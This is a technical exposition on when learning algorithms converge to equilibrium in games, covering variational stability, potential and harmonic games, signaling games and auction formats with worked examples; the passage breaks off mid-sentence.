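Bichler and colleagues constructed a game whose equilibrium attracts all nearby paths although it is not variationally stable. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, with payoffs −½x₁² − 4x₁x₂ and −¼x₂² + x₁x₂. The game gradient is

F = (−x₁ − 4x₂, x₁ − ½x₂),

and the only equilibrium is the origin. Player 1 wants the opposite sign to player 2, who wants the same sign as player 1. The moves from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1) therefore all raise the mover's payoff, which rules out an ordinal potential. The inner product F(x)·x equals −x₁² − 3x₁x₂ − ½x₂². On the line x₂ = −x₁ this is 3x₁²/2, which is positive however close the players are to the origin. The game is thus not monotone, and the Minty condition fails.

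The players still spiral into the origin. Let V = x₁² + 4x₂². Along a path inside the square,

dV/dt = 2x₁(−x₁ − 4x₂) + 8x₂(x₁ − ½x₂) = −2x₁² − 4x₂²,

so V is a Lyapunov function. Bichler and colleagues use x₁² + 2x₂² instead. Its derivative is −2(x₁ + x₂)², which vanishes on the line x₂ = −x₁, so V gives a more direct proof. In discrete time, gradient ascent converges from nearby for any step size below ⅓.

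The coefficient 4 in V is one of Rosen's player weights. With weights 1 and 4, the inner product becomes −x₁² − 2x₂², and the game satisfies Rosen's condition. The unweighted tests fail only because of the units of the two payoffs. Multiplying player 2's payoff by four would make the game strictly monotone.

With three players, convergence is possible even when no weights help. Suppose

F = (−x₁ − 3x₃, 3x₁ − x₂, 4x₂ − 4x₃).

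The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian solve λ³ + 6λ² + 9λ + 40 = 0. They all have negative real parts because 6·9 is greater than 40, so the origin attracts all nearby paths. Now give the players positive weights r₁, r₂ and r₃, and require that the weighted inner product is never positive near the origin. Setting one player's number to zero at a time gives three conditions:

9r₂ ≤ 4r₁, r₃ ≤ r₂ and 9r₁ ≤ 16r₃.

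Together they imply r₁ ≤ (64/81)r₁, which is impossible for a positive weight. Improving moves can also form a cycle, as in the spiral game, so there is no ordinal potential either.

### Strategic complements

Players' strategies are strategic complements if an increase in one player's strategy never makes an increase less attractive to another. When each strategy is a single number, the condition is

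∂²uᵢ/∂xⱼ∂xᵢ ≥ 0 for all i ≠ j.

Bichler and colleagues list strategic complements as another condition under which learning converges, citing 1991 work by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Convergence to the same equilibrium from every starting point also requires that the equilibrium be unique. Battle of the sexes, for example, has strategic complements but more than one equilibrium, so where the players end up depends on where they start.

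The proof for projected gradient ascent compares learning paths from different starting points. If one profile is at least as high as another for every player and the steps are small, it remains so after one round of learning, because higher strategies never lower anyone else's entry of F. Players who all start at their lowest strategies cannot go lower in the first round, so by the same comparison their strategies never fall, and they approach a fixed point. Players who all start at their highest strategies come down to a fixed point in the same way. Every other path stays between these two. If payoffs are concave and there is only one equilibrium, both paths converge to it, so every path between them does too.

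This argument works in some games that have no Minty point. For example, let F(x) = (3x₂ − x₁, x₁/5 − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. The only equilibrium is the origin, and all paths converge to it. But when x₁ = x₂ > 0, the inner product of F(x) and x is 1.2x₁², which is positive, so the players can move away from the origin before they approach it.

### Eliminating dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if some pure or mixed alternative earns more whatever the other players do. Deleting a dominated strategy can make further strategies dominated. A game is dominance solvable if repeated deletion leaves just one profile, which is then the only equilibrium.

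Suppose player 1 can burn one unit of money. Player 2 can pay 1 for a bet that returns 5 if player 1 does so. Burning money is dominated, and once we delete it, betting is dominated too. If p and q are the probabilities of burning and betting, then F = (−1, 5p − 1) and

F(x)·(x − x*) = −p − q + 5pq.

The sum is 3 at p = q = 1, so the Minty condition fails. If both players start at 0.6, player 2 bets more often at first and play moves away from the equilibrium. Once p falls below 1/5, betting loses player 2 money on average, and q falls too. Weighting the players again restores the inequality. If player 1's part counts five times, the sum becomes −5p(1 − q) − q, which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium.

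Dual averaging converges in every finite dominance-solvable game, provided the step sizes have an infinite sum. At each step, the running payoff total of a dominated action falls further behind that of the strategy that dominates it, by at least a fixed multiple of the step size. The gap therefore grows without limit, and the action's probability goes to zero. Actions that become dominated once it is removed then fall behind in the same way, and after finitely many rounds of elimination only the equilibrium is left.

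Low regret is not enough for this argument. Mertikopoulos and Zhou cite a 2013 result by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that no-regret play may approach strategies that put weight only on strictly dominated actions.

Games with strategic complements and a single equilibrium are also dominance solvable, although deleting the dominated strategies may take infinitely many rounds. Any strategy below a player's smallest best reply to the others' lowest strategies is dominated, because moving up to that reply raises the player's payoff when the others play their lowest strategies, and raises it at least as much when they play higher ones. Repeating this deletion from below and from above leaves only the equilibrium.

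### Harmonic games

Harmonic games are the counterpart of potential games. As Legacci, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2024) explain in *No-regret learning in harmonic games*, every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game, and the split is unique apart from changes that do not affect the equilibria. In terms of F, the balance that defines a harmonic game, with positive weights mᵢ and an x* that uses every action, is

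Σᵢ mᵢ Fᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x*ᵢ) = 0 for every profile x.

This is the Minty inequality with player weights and an equals sign. Two-player zero-sum games belong to this class if they have an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions.

A harmonic game has no strict equilibrium. At a strict equilibrium, every player would lose by switching strategies, so every term of the sum that defines a harmonic game would be positive, but that sum must be zero. In a finite game, only strict equilibria are variationally stable, so harmonic games have no variationally stable point.

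The weights can make the difference between passing and failing the Minty test. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (October 2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, describe a family of games with three players and two actions each. Let rᵢ be the difference between the probabilities of player i's two actions. In one of these games the payoffs are

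u₁ = r₁(4r₃ − 6r₂), u₂ = r₂(3r₁ − 4r₃), u₃ = r₃(6r₂ − 3r₁).

When the payoffs are weighted by 3, 6 and 4, they always sum to zero, and the game is harmonic. Its equilibria form a line segment through the centre, on which r₁, r₂ and r₃ are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 3. Without weights, the payoffs at r = (1, −1, 0) sum to 3, so the centre is not a Minty point. The other equilibria are not Minty points either, and the game is not monotone.

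Legacci and colleagues proved that continuous-time dual averaging returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often in every harmonic game. If the players add a look-ahead step, as in the optimistic and extragradient methods, their play converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, and each player's total regret stays bounded.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that this happens at a geometric rate with a small constant step size and the entropy penalty or certain similar ones, meaning that a bound on the distance to equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per round. The theorem requires a regularity condition on the game, which always holds when each player's payoff is a sum of two-player interactions. The theorem also identifies the limit when there are many equilibria. In the example, the players converge to the point of the segment closest to their starting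 point, using a weighted distance derived from the penalty. Without the look-ahead step, dual averaging in games with such two-player interactions moves away from interior equilibria at a geometric rate.

### Signaling games

In a signaling game, a Sender privately learns their type and chooses a signal. A Receiver sees the signal, updates their beliefs about the type by Bayes' rule, and chooses an action. Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (November 2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, show that the global conditions can fail even in a very simple signaling game.

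The example has two equally likely types, two signals and two actions. The Receiver earns 1 if the action matches the type. The Sender earns 1.5 for an honest signal, meaning one that matches the type, plus 1 if the Receiver's action matches the type. An honest signal earns at least 1.5 and a dishonest one at most 1, so the Sender should always be honest. In the only equilibrium, the Sender is honest and the Receiver believes the signal.

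Now suppose the Sender always gives the wrong signal and the Receiver always does the opposite of what it suggests. For each type, the Sender would gain ½ by switching to the honest signal while the Receiver's strategy stayed fixed. For each signal, the Receiver would lose 1 by believing it. The sum in the Minty condition is therefore −½ − ½ + 1 + 1 = 1, which is positive, as in the game with the burnt money.

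Player weights help here as well. Let A be the sum of the two types' probabilities of sending the wrong signal, and B the sum of the Receiver's probabilities of disbelieving each signal. If F is the gradient of the players' expected payoffs, then

F(x)·(x − x*) = ½A(B − 5/2) + ½B(A − 1).

Weighting the Sender's part by four changes this to −½(5A(2 − B) + B). Since B is at most 2, this expression is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. Continuous-time gradient ascent therefore converges from every starting point in this example, even though the unweighted Minty condition fails.

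Sahitaj and colleagues prove that in any finite signaling game with equally many types, signals and actions, an equilibrium in which every signal has positive probability is variationally stable exactly when it is strict, as in ordinary finite games. Dual averaging and the closely related mirror ascent then converge to it if they start close enough. The region covered by the proof can be small; in the example, it contains only profiles in which the probabilities of all wrong signals and actions add up to less than 1/16.

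In the experiments, learning converged from much further away. The algorithms were projected gradient ascent, mirror ascent, optimistic mirror ascent and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. In five of the seven families of games, all five with strict equilibria, practically every run converged, even from random starting points. These families include games in which all types send the same signal in equilibrium, a case the theorem does not cover. In a sixth family, with several equilibria of this kind, between 48 and 98 percent of runs converged, depending on the algorithm and the starting points. The seventh family has only a mixed equilibrium. Optimistic mirror ascent reached it in every run, and the other three algorithms never did.

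## Why auctions are not potential games

First-price, second-price and all-pay auctions have no exact potential function. Because the highest bidder wins the whole prize, a slightly higher bid can move it from one bidder to another, and no single function can match the change in each bidder's payoff when that bidder changes their bid. Some auctions come closer to having a potential function than others, and learning tends to reach equilibrium in the closer ones.

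### A loop of four moves

Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 10. Bidder 1 bids either 1 or 3, and bidder 2 bids either 0 or 2. At bids of 1 and 0, bidder 1 wins and earns a profit of 9. If bidder 1 raises the bid to 3, that profit changes by −2. Bidder 2 then raises to 2 but still loses, so bidder 2's profit changes by 0. Bidder 1 returns to 1 and loses the item, a change of −7. Finally, bidder 2 returns to 0 and gives up a profit of 8. The bids are back where they started, but the changes in profit sum to −17, whereas they would sum to zero if the game had an exact potential.

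The table shows the same loop in reverse, which turns the losses into gains. It also covers the other two formats and a lottery contest, in which both bidders pay their bids and each bidder's probability of winning is their share of the total bid.

| Move | First-price | Second-price | All-pay | Lottery contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 2 raises from 0 to 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 4.67 |
| Bidder 1 raises from 1 to 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0.67 |
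| Bidder 2 drops from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Bidder 1 drops from 3 to 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 17 | 17 | 20 | 5.33 |

None of the sums is zero, so none of these games has an exact potential.

In the first-price and second-price columns, no mover loses and some gain. Voorneveld and Norde (1996), in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games*, call this a weak improvement cycle and show that a game with an ordinal potential cannot contain one. The potential would have to rise with every gain and stay constant whenever the mover is indifferent, so it could not return to its starting value at the end of the cycle. A generalized ordinal potential may change when the mover is indifferent, so these two cycles do not rule one out.

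In the all-pay auction, bidders who take turns improving their payoffs can cycle forever. They outbid each other until the loser drops to zero to avoid paying for a losing bid. The winner can then bid less too, and the outbidding starts again. Every move in this cycle strictly improves the payoff of the bidder who makes it, so the game doesn't have even a generalized ordinal potential.

### Improvements that end

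A losing bid costs nothing in a first-price auction, so the loser has no reason to withdraw it. As a result, any sequence of profitable bid changes must end if two bidders move one at a time, choose from a finite list of bids below their values, and break ties by a coin toss. Under these conditions, the second-highest bid never falls. The winner can gain by bidding less, but not by going below the loser's bid. The loser can gain only by matching or beating the winning bid, which makes the old winning bid the new second-highest one.

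The second-highest bid can rise only a finite number of times. While it stays constant, the winner can lower the winning bid only a finite number of times, and the bidders can break a tie at most once. Every improvement path therefore ends at a pure equilibrium, and this version of the auction has a generalized ordinal potential.

The argument fails when bidders use mixed strategies and follow their gradients. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) gives an example with values of 5 and 3 and integer bids below those values. At one mixed profile, a gradient step of size 0.01 lowers the expected second-highest bid from 0.1400 to 0.1393. At another, a step of that size raises the total amount the bidders could gain by deviating from 0.750 to 0.756. The length of a bidder's gradient can also rise. So none of these natural candidates can serve as a potential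 or Lyapunov function for gradient ascent.

### Private values

Private information makes the expected payoffs smooth, but it doesn't make the game Jacobian symmetric. Suppose both bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 1, and a bidder with value x bids b₁x or b₂x, where b₁ is below b₂. In a first-price auction, bidder 1 wins with probability b₁x/b₂. Averaging over the values gives the expected payoffs

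u₁ = b₁(1 − b₁)/(3b₂) and u₂ = (1 − b₂)(½ − b₁²/(6b₂²)).

The cross-derivatives are

∂²u₁/∂b₂∂b₁ = −(1 − 2b₁)/(3b₂²) and ∂²u₂/∂b₁∂b₂ = b₁(2 − b₂)/(3b₂³).

At b₁ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.5, the cross-derivatives are about −0.27 and 1.6. An exact potential requires them to be equal, and even a weighted potential requires them to have the same sign, so neither exists. They still differ near the equilibrium, where both bidders bid half their values. As b₁ and b₂ approach ½ with b₁ below b₂, the cross-derivatives approach 0 and 2.

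Allowing other bid functions does not create a potential, because a potential for the full game would also be a potential for the game restricted to linear bids, and that game has none.

The same calculation gives −0.80 and 1.07 for the second-price auction, and −1.33 and 2.13 for the all-pay auction. The two numbers differ by 1.87 in both the first-price and second-price auctions, whose loops also both sum to 17.

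### Why the influence is lopsided

In a game with an exact potential, players influence each other's incentives symmetrically, as the two firms in the earlier examples do.

In the four-move loop, the bidders affect each other's incentive to raise in opposite directions. When bidder 2 bids 0, bidder 1 loses 2 by raising from 1 to 3, but when bidder 2 bids 2, the same raise wins the item and earns 7. Bidder 2's higher bid therefore increases bidder 1's gain from raising by 9. Bidder 1's higher bid reduces bidder 2's gain from raising by 8, from 8 to 0, because a bid of 2 no longer wins. The difference between these changes, 9 − (−8) = 17, is the total gain around the loop.

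This effect is weaker in a contest because a higher bid shifts only part of the probability of winning. In a lottery contest for a prize worth v, the cross-derivatives are v(b₁ − b₂)/(b₁ + b₂)³ and its negative. They differ whenever the bids differ, but the difference shrinks to zero as the bids approach each other. In an auction, by contrast, the whole prize passes from one bidder to the other exactly where the bids cross.

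The payment rule matters less. With the same bids, each bidder earns more in a second-price auction than in a first-price auction by

(highest bid of all) − (highest bid among the rivals).

This also holds for losers and tied bidders, for whom the difference is zero. A bidder cannot influence the second term, so the extra payoff affects incentives only through the highest bid overall, which is the same function for everyone. Switching from one payment rule to the other therefore adds an exact potential game and leaves every loop sum unchanged. The all-pay rule also charges the losers, which changes the loop sums.

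### Splitting a game into two parts

A game without a potential may still be close to a game that has one. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, make this precise for finite games. They draw a graph with one node for each profile of actions and an edge between any two profiles that differ in one player's action. They label each edge with that player's gain from the change. Any part of a player's payoff that depends only on the other players' actions does not affect these gains, and they separate it out as the nonstrategic part of the game.

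The rest splits into the potential and harmonic parts mentioned earlier. In the potential part, the gain along each edge is the change in some function φ. In the harmonic part, the gains from every player's possible switches to other actions sum to zero at each profile. Under this original, narrower definition of a harmonic game, uniform mixing is always an equilibrium. To find φ, we use least squares to choose the function whose changes best match the actual gains, and the remainder is the harmonic part.

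For a single loop of four profiles, the harmonic part of each move is the loop sum divided by four. In the first-price loop, this is 17/4 = 4.25. Subtracting it from the gains of 8, 7, 0 and 2 leaves 3.75, 2.75, −4.25 and −2.25. These are the changes in φ, and they sum to zero.

Rock–paper–scissors shows that a game of pure conflict can have both a potential part and a harmonic part. If the three pairings have stakes of 3x, 3y and 3z, the harmonic part is ordinary rock–paper–scissors with the average stake, x + y + z. The potential part is zero only if the stakes are equal.

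A small harmonic part limits how far players can end up from equilibrium. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2011), in *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games*, consider a game where each player's gain from changing strategy is within δ of the corresponding gain in some potential game. If the players move one at a time and always improve, they end up among profiles where no player can gain more than δ times the number of profiles. This is because the potential's changes sum to zero around any loop, so the players' gains around a loop that visits each profile at most once sum to at most δ times its length. Each gain is positive, so none can exceed this total.

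The bound is too loose to be of much use for auctions. In the first-price loop, δ is 4.25 and there are four profiles, so the bound allows gains of up to 17 in an auction for an item worth 10. A realistic number of bids gives many more profiles, so the bound is even weaker.

### Measuring potentialness

*Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* turns the decomposition into a score. Let D_P and D_H list the potential and harmonic parts of all the gains. The potentialness of a game is

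P = ‖D_P‖ / (‖D_P‖ + ‖D_H‖).

The score is 1 for exact potential games and 0 for harmonic games. For the four-move loops above, it is 0.38 in the all-pay auction, 0.44 in the first-price auction, 0.50 in the second-price auction and 0.64 in the lottery contest.

In the study, the prisoner's dilemma scores 1 and matching pennies scores 0. A version of battle of the sexes with no exact potential scores 0.94. Shapley's three-action game, where fictitious play is known to cycle, scores 0.36. Exponential weights reach a pure equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes, but do not converge in matching pennies or Shapley's game.

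The main test uses random games with 2 to 10 players and 2 to 24 actions, though not every combination. For each size, the study draws a million games whose payoffs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. It sorts them by potentialness into 20 bands and runs exponential weights, with each player starting from a uniform mix over their actions. A run counts as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, no player could raise their payoff by more than about one part in 100 million.

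Games with higher potentialness more often have a strict equilibrium. Among the games that have one, play reaches equilibrium more often when potentialness is higher. Play rarely converges in games with potentialness below 0.4, but it converges in most games above 0.6. The pattern is the same when play starts from random points.

Larger random games have lower and less varied scores, largely because of the number of dimensions in their potential and harmonic parts. With two players and h actions each, the potential parts form a space of h² − 1 dimensions and the harmonic parts a space of (h − 1)². Independent random payoffs spread evenly over these dimensions on average, so the score approaches ½ as h grows. With more players, the harmonic space grows faster than the potential space. For ten players with two actions each, the harmonic space has about four times as many dimensions as the potential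 space, and a typical score is about ⅓.

### Scores for auctions and contests

The study's economic games have two bidders with known values and up to about 25 evenly spaced bids. The all-pay auction scores lowest, first-price and second-price auctions score much higher, and contests score highest. Exponential weights converge in all of these games except the all-pay auction, which has no pure equilibrium when values are known.

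The scores stabilize as the grid of bids becomes finer, but the set of equilibria can still change. The symmetric first-price auction has a single pure equilibrium, which is strict, when there are 21 possible bids, but with 20 it also has a second one that is not strict.

The study then changes the balance between the two parts of each game and runs the algorithm from 100 random starting points for each mixture. Play converges above a threshold of potentialness that differs from game to game and is the point where a strict equilibrium appears. Much of the reason potentialness predicts convergence in auctions therefore seems to be that a strict equilibrium exists, which was already known to attract nearby play. The results for random games suggest that potentialness adds information, on average, about the size of the region of attraction, but games with similar scores differ widely in how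 often play converges from random starting points.

Potentialness rises in every auction format as the number of possible private values grows. The experiment has two bidders, who choose from four bids and have up to four possible values each. It allows only strategies in which a higher value never leads to a lower bid, which with four values leaves 35 strategies per bidder instead of 256. The increase in potentialness is especially large in the all-pay auction, which gains a pure Bayes-Nash equilibrium when there are two or four possible values, and the algorithm then finds it. Potentialness probably rises because uncertainty about the rival's value smooths the effect of raising a bid slightly.

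The score has two weaknesses as a predictor. It depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If we double player 1's payoffs in the earlier battle of the sexes, nobody's incentives change, but the score falls from 1 to about 0.75. This matters less in auctions, where all payoffs are amounts of money. The score also takes a lot of computation, because the matrix that separates the two parts grows exponentially with the number of players. Among random games with more than two actions per player, the largest that the study describes in detail have three players with 12 actions each or four players with seven.

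A low score is also a warning only about some learning rules, since players who add a look-ahead step converge even in harmonic games.

### Formats with an improvement argument

Some auctions do have a function that rises as bidders improve their payoffs, provided they choose their best replies in a particular way. The clearest example is item bidding, in which a seller runs separate second-price auctions for several items at once, and bidders care about which combination they win. *Bayesian combinatorial auctions*, by Christodoulou, Kovács and Schapira, assumes that each bidder's preferences are fractionally subadditive, which means that the bidder has several lists of item values and a bundle is worth the highest total that any one list gives it.

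In the Potential Procedure, bidders take turns. Each bidder picks the most profitable bundle at current prices and finds the list that gives this bundle its value. The bidder then bids the listed amounts on the items in the bundle and zero on everything else. The sum of each item's highest bid acts as a potential.

To see why, let R be the sum of the rivals' highest bids on all items. The procedure never lets a bidder's bids on a bundle add up to more than the bundle is worth to that bidder. Before the update, the sum of the highest bids is therefore at most R plus the bidder's current payoff. After the update, the bids on the chosen bundle add up to exactly its value, so the sum is at least R plus the new payoff. The update therefore raises the sum by at least the bidder's gain in payoff. Since each bidder has finitely many lists, the procedure must end at a pure equilibrium.

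The procedure can take exponentially many steps, but *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (Dütting and Kesselheim, 2016) proves that once every bidder has updated once, the total value of the allocation is always at least a third of the maximum. If preferences are only subadditive, meaning that two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values, a pure equilibrium may not exist and the procedure may never end.

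The choice among best replies matters because a second-price bidder often has many. Suppose the price of an item is zero, and a bidder who values it at 1 bids more than it is worth to anyone else. This is a best reply, since the bidder wins the item and pays nothing, and no rival can then profit by outbidding them. Play stops there even if another bidder values the item at 100.

For lottery contests in which all contestants have the same costs, *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests* (2023) uses a function that each contestant's best reply minimises, given the others' efforts. The argument depends on equal costs, and best replies can cycle without them. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and effort costs the weaker contestant 1 per unit. That contestant's best reply is zero effort once the rival's effort reaches 1. A rival whose cost per unit is 4/25 or less can reach that level, after which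 the weaker contestant stops competing and the cycle starts again.

*Asynchronous Proportional Response Dynamics in Markets with Adversarial Scheduling* (2023) uses a similar function for bidding games based on Fisher markets, where buyers have fixed budgets to spend on several goods. When bidders take turns playing best replies, their bids converge to the set of pure equilibria.

Best replies can also converge without a potential function. *Side-by-side first-price auctions with imperfect bidders* (2025) considers two bidders, each of whose best reply rises with the other's bid. When they take turns replying, their bids move in one direction until they reach the only equilibrium. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (2026) studies bidders who scale all their bids up or down to stay within a budget. Under a condition on how spending responds to bids, each round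 of best replies shrinks the largest distance from equilibrium by at least a fixed fraction, even if all bidders adjust at once.

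## Why first-price and second-price auctions fail the variational tests

An auction without a potential function could still be monotone or have a Minty point, and either property would guarantee that some learning rule reaches equilibrium. Neither the first-price nor the second-price auction is monotone. Honest bidding is a Minty point of the second-price auction, but the first-price auction has no Minty point, even with two bidders and uniform values. The failures in both formats come from bid functions with nearly flat stretches, where a slightly higher bid overtakes many rivals at once.

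### Violations on a grid

Learning algorithms often work with finitely many values and bids, and violations are easy to find in such auctions. In *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023) consider a first-price auction with two bidders whose values and bids lie on the same evenly spaced grid between 0 and 1. Nobody wins if the bids tie. A strategy assigns a probability to each bid at each value.

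This auction has two symmetric pure equilibria. Each bidder bids half their value, rounded up to the nearest allowed bid in one equilibrium and rounded down in the other. A strictly monotone game has at most one equilibrium, so this game is not strictly monotone.

The two equilibria are not even locally variationally stable, because in a finite game only strict equilibria are. Suppose the grid has steps of 0.05 and a bidder's value is 0.15. Half of that is 0.075, which is not an allowed bid. If the rival rounds down, a bid of 0.05 leaves a profit of 0.10 and beats 2 of the 21 possible rival values, while a bid of 0.10 leaves a profit of 0.05 and beats 4 of them. Both bids earn the same on average, so the equilibrium is not strict. If the bidders round up, a bidder with a value of 0.05 earns nothing from either bid, because bidding 0.05 leaves no profit and bidding 0 never wins. The two equilibria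 also do not belong to a larger variationally stable set, because such a set would be convex, and Bichler and colleagues checked numerically that a mixture of the two is not an equilibrium.

Rounding causes these problems, so they might disappear when values and bids are continuous. Collusion causes another violation that does not depend on rounding. If both bidders bid a quarter of their value on a fine grid, each earns about 0.250. A bidder who alone switches to half their value wins more often but pays twice as much for each win, and earns only about 0.229. In a finite game, the product F(x)·(x − x*) is the total that the players would lose by switching individually to x*. Here that total is about 0.04, so the equilibrium is not a Minty point.

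This result depends on how a bidder moves towards equilibrium. When strategies are lists of probabilities, a bidder who bids a quarter of their value does so by sometimes bidding half of it instead. When strategies are bid functions, the bidder can raise every bid gradually. Against a rival who bids a quarter of their value, the bidder's payoff then rises from 0.250 to 0.271 at bids of about a third of the value, before falling to 0.229 at half. The first small increase is profitable, so the gradient points towards equilibrium. The same pair of strategies therefore violates the Minty inequality when strategies are lists of probabilities but satisfies it when they are bid functions.

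*Beyond Monotonicity* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the conditions on whole bid functions. If a condition held for these functions, it could explain why algorithms also converge on a grid where the condition fails. In the paper's model, all bidders draw their values independently from the same distribution and use the same bid function, as in symmetric self-play. A bid function β starts at β(0) = 0, never exceeds 1, and has a slope of at least δ everywhere, for some small δ > 0.

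### The payoff from a slightly higher bid

Let G(v) be the probability that all rivals' values are below v, and let g be its derivative. With two bidders and uniform values, G(v) = v and g(v) = 1. Suppose all rivals use the bid function β and a bidder with value v bids b. This bid beats every rival whose value is below φ(b), where φ is the inverse of β, so the expected payoff in a first-price auction is

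(v − b) G(φ(b)).

The slope of the inverse function φ is 1/β′. If the bidder also uses β, then φ(b) = v, and the derivative of the payoff with respect to the bid is

D(v) = (v − β(v)) g(v)/β′(v) − G(v).

The first term is the profit from overtaking rivals who bid almost the same amount. The second is the cost of paying more in auctions that the bidder would have won anyway. In a second-price auction this cost is absent, because the winner pays the highest losing bid. A rival whom the bidder only just overtakes has bid almost β(v), so the profit from overtaking is the same as before:

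D(v) = (v − β(v)) g(v)/β′(v).

The factor 1/β′ measures how closely the rivals' bids are bunched. Suppose there are two bidders with uniform values, and one raises a bid by 0.01. If β has slope 1 at that point, the higher bid overtakes the rival over a range of values 0.01 wide, and the probability of winning rises by one percentage point. If the slope is only 0.1, the range is ten times as wide and the probability rises by ten percentage points. If β were flat there, the payoff would jump.

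A bidder who learns a bid function changes the bids for many values at once. Let d(v) be the direction of the change and f the density of the bidder's own value. The expected payoff then changes at the rate

F(β)·d = ∫ d(v) D(v) f(v) dv.

Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues prove in *The Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games*, a longer version of the paper, that this rate is finite and depends continuously on d. They need the minimum slope δ because their bound on the derivative is proportional to 1/δ.

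The formulas also give the familiar equilibria. In the second-price auction, D(v) is zero for every v only if β(v) = v. In the first-price auction, setting D(v) to zero gives β′G + βg = vg. The left side is the derivative of Gβ, so

β*(v) = (1/G(v)) ∫₀ᵛ y g(y) dy.

For two bidders with uniform values, this is v/2.

### Neither auction is monotone

When all bidders use the same bid function β, the derivatives for the two auctions differ only by G(v), which does not depend on β. The monotonicity test compares F at two bid functions, so G(v) cancels. The two auctions therefore get the same result on this test, just as they have the same loop sums in the test for a potential function.

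A bid function with two slopes is enough to show that they fail. From here on, there are two bidders with uniform values. Let both of them use slope b₁ for values up to ½ and slope b₂ above it. Raising b₁ lifts the bid of a low-value bidder in proportion to the value, and it lifts every bid for values above ½ by the same amount. Raising b₂ changes only the bids for values above ½. Integrating D(v) against these two changes gives the game gradient of the first-price auction:

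F = ( (3 − 2b₁)/(16b₂) + 1/(24b₁) − 1/3, (5 − 3b₁ − 7b₂)/(48b₂) ).

For the second-price auction, we add 11/48 to the first entry and 5/48 to the second.

In the first-price auction, F is about (0.333, 0.271) at the slopes (1, 0.1) and (0.088, 0.094) at the slopes (0.9, 0.2). From the second pair to the first, F changes by (0.245, 0.177) and the slopes change by (0.1, −0.1), so the inner product of these changes is about 0.007. In a monotone game, it would be zero or negative.

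The upper part of the bid function is flatter at (1, 0.1), so overtaking is easier and both entries of F are larger. The entry for b₁ grows more, because changing b₁ shifts every bid in the upper half by the full amount, while changing b₂ hardly shifts those just above ½. Raising b₁ and lowering b₂ can therefore make it more attractive to raise b₁ further.

Some extragradient methods converge under the weaker conditions of pseudo-monotonicity and quasi-monotonicity, so Bichler and colleagues test these conditions too. Their counterexamples compare a bid function β, which has slope 0.61 everywhere, with a bid function β̂, which has a different slope on each third of the range of values.

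| Auction | Slopes of β̂ | F(β)·(β̂ − β) | F(β̂)·(β̂ − β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 1, 0.09, 0.63 | −0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| First-price | 1, 0.10, 0.63 | −0.0002 | 0.0007 |

The negative numbers mean that at β, a small move towards β̂ lowers a bidder's payoff, and the positive numbers mean that at β̂, a small move further away from β raises it. Quasi-monotonicity rules out this combination, so both auctions violate it and therefore also violate pseudo-monotonicity, which is a stronger condition. The values are small, but their signs are certain because the values are integrals of simple polynomials, exact apart from rounding.

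The middle third of β̂ is nearly flat, which multiplies the profit from overtaking by about ten. For values between 0.375 and roughly 0.58, β̂ is above β in both auctions, yet bidders still gain by raising their bids. These increases move the bids further from β and account for much of the positive result.

If bidders may use different bid functions, strict monotonicity fails in the second-price auction simply because the auction has several equilibria, as Bichler and colleagues point out. One is the earlier example with constant bids of 1 and 0. Ahunbay and colleagues note that other models of the first-price auction, with and without private information, also lack both monotonicity and a potential function.

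### Honest bidding as a Minty point

Although the second-price auction is not monotone, the gradient always points towards honest bidding. With β*(v) = v, the product in the Minty condition is

F(β)·(β − β*) = −∫ (v − β(v))² (g(v)/β′(v)) f(v) dv.

This is negative for every bid function other than honest bidding, because a bidder who bids above or below their value gains by moving the bid slightly toward it. The slope of β affects only the strength of this incentive, not its direction. Monotonicity fails because it depends on both, while the Minty condition depends only on the direction.

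Honest bidding is globally variationally stable, and it remains so when two bidders learn separate bid functions from this strategy set. Each bidder's part of the product is then zero or negative whatever the rival does, because honest bidding is optimal against any rival. Both parts can be zero only if both bidders are honest. Every bid by the bidder with the lower maximum bid is close to some possible rival bid, so any dishonest bid by this bidder makes the product negative. If this bidder is honest, both maximum bids are 1, and the same argument applies to the other bidder. The equilibrium with constant bids of 1 and 0 does not contradict this, because the strategy set excludes flat bid functions.

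The consequences for learning depend on how many slopes the bidders can adjust. Suppose both use the same bid function with a fixed number of slopes, all at least δ and bounded above because bids cannot exceed 1. The product is then at most −α times the squared distance between the slopes and their equilibrium values, for some α > 0. This is strong variational stability, so projected gradient ascent with small enough steps converges to honest bidding from every starting point.

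This argument fails for arbitrary bid functions. The product limits how far the bids are from honest bidding on average, but it barely constrains the slopes of the bid functions, and the gradient is sensitive to those slopes. A bid function can zigzag closely around the diagonal, so that its slopes are far from 1 even though the bids are almost honest.

Bichler and colleagues therefore turn to optimistic dual extrapolation, a more elaborate relative of the extragradient method that Chaobing Song and colleagues published in 2020. It needs a Minty point and a limit on how fast the gradient changes. To obtain that limit, they measure distances with an inner product that includes the slopes, and they restrict the slopes to lie between δ and 1/δ. After K rounds, the method returns a bid function β̂ with

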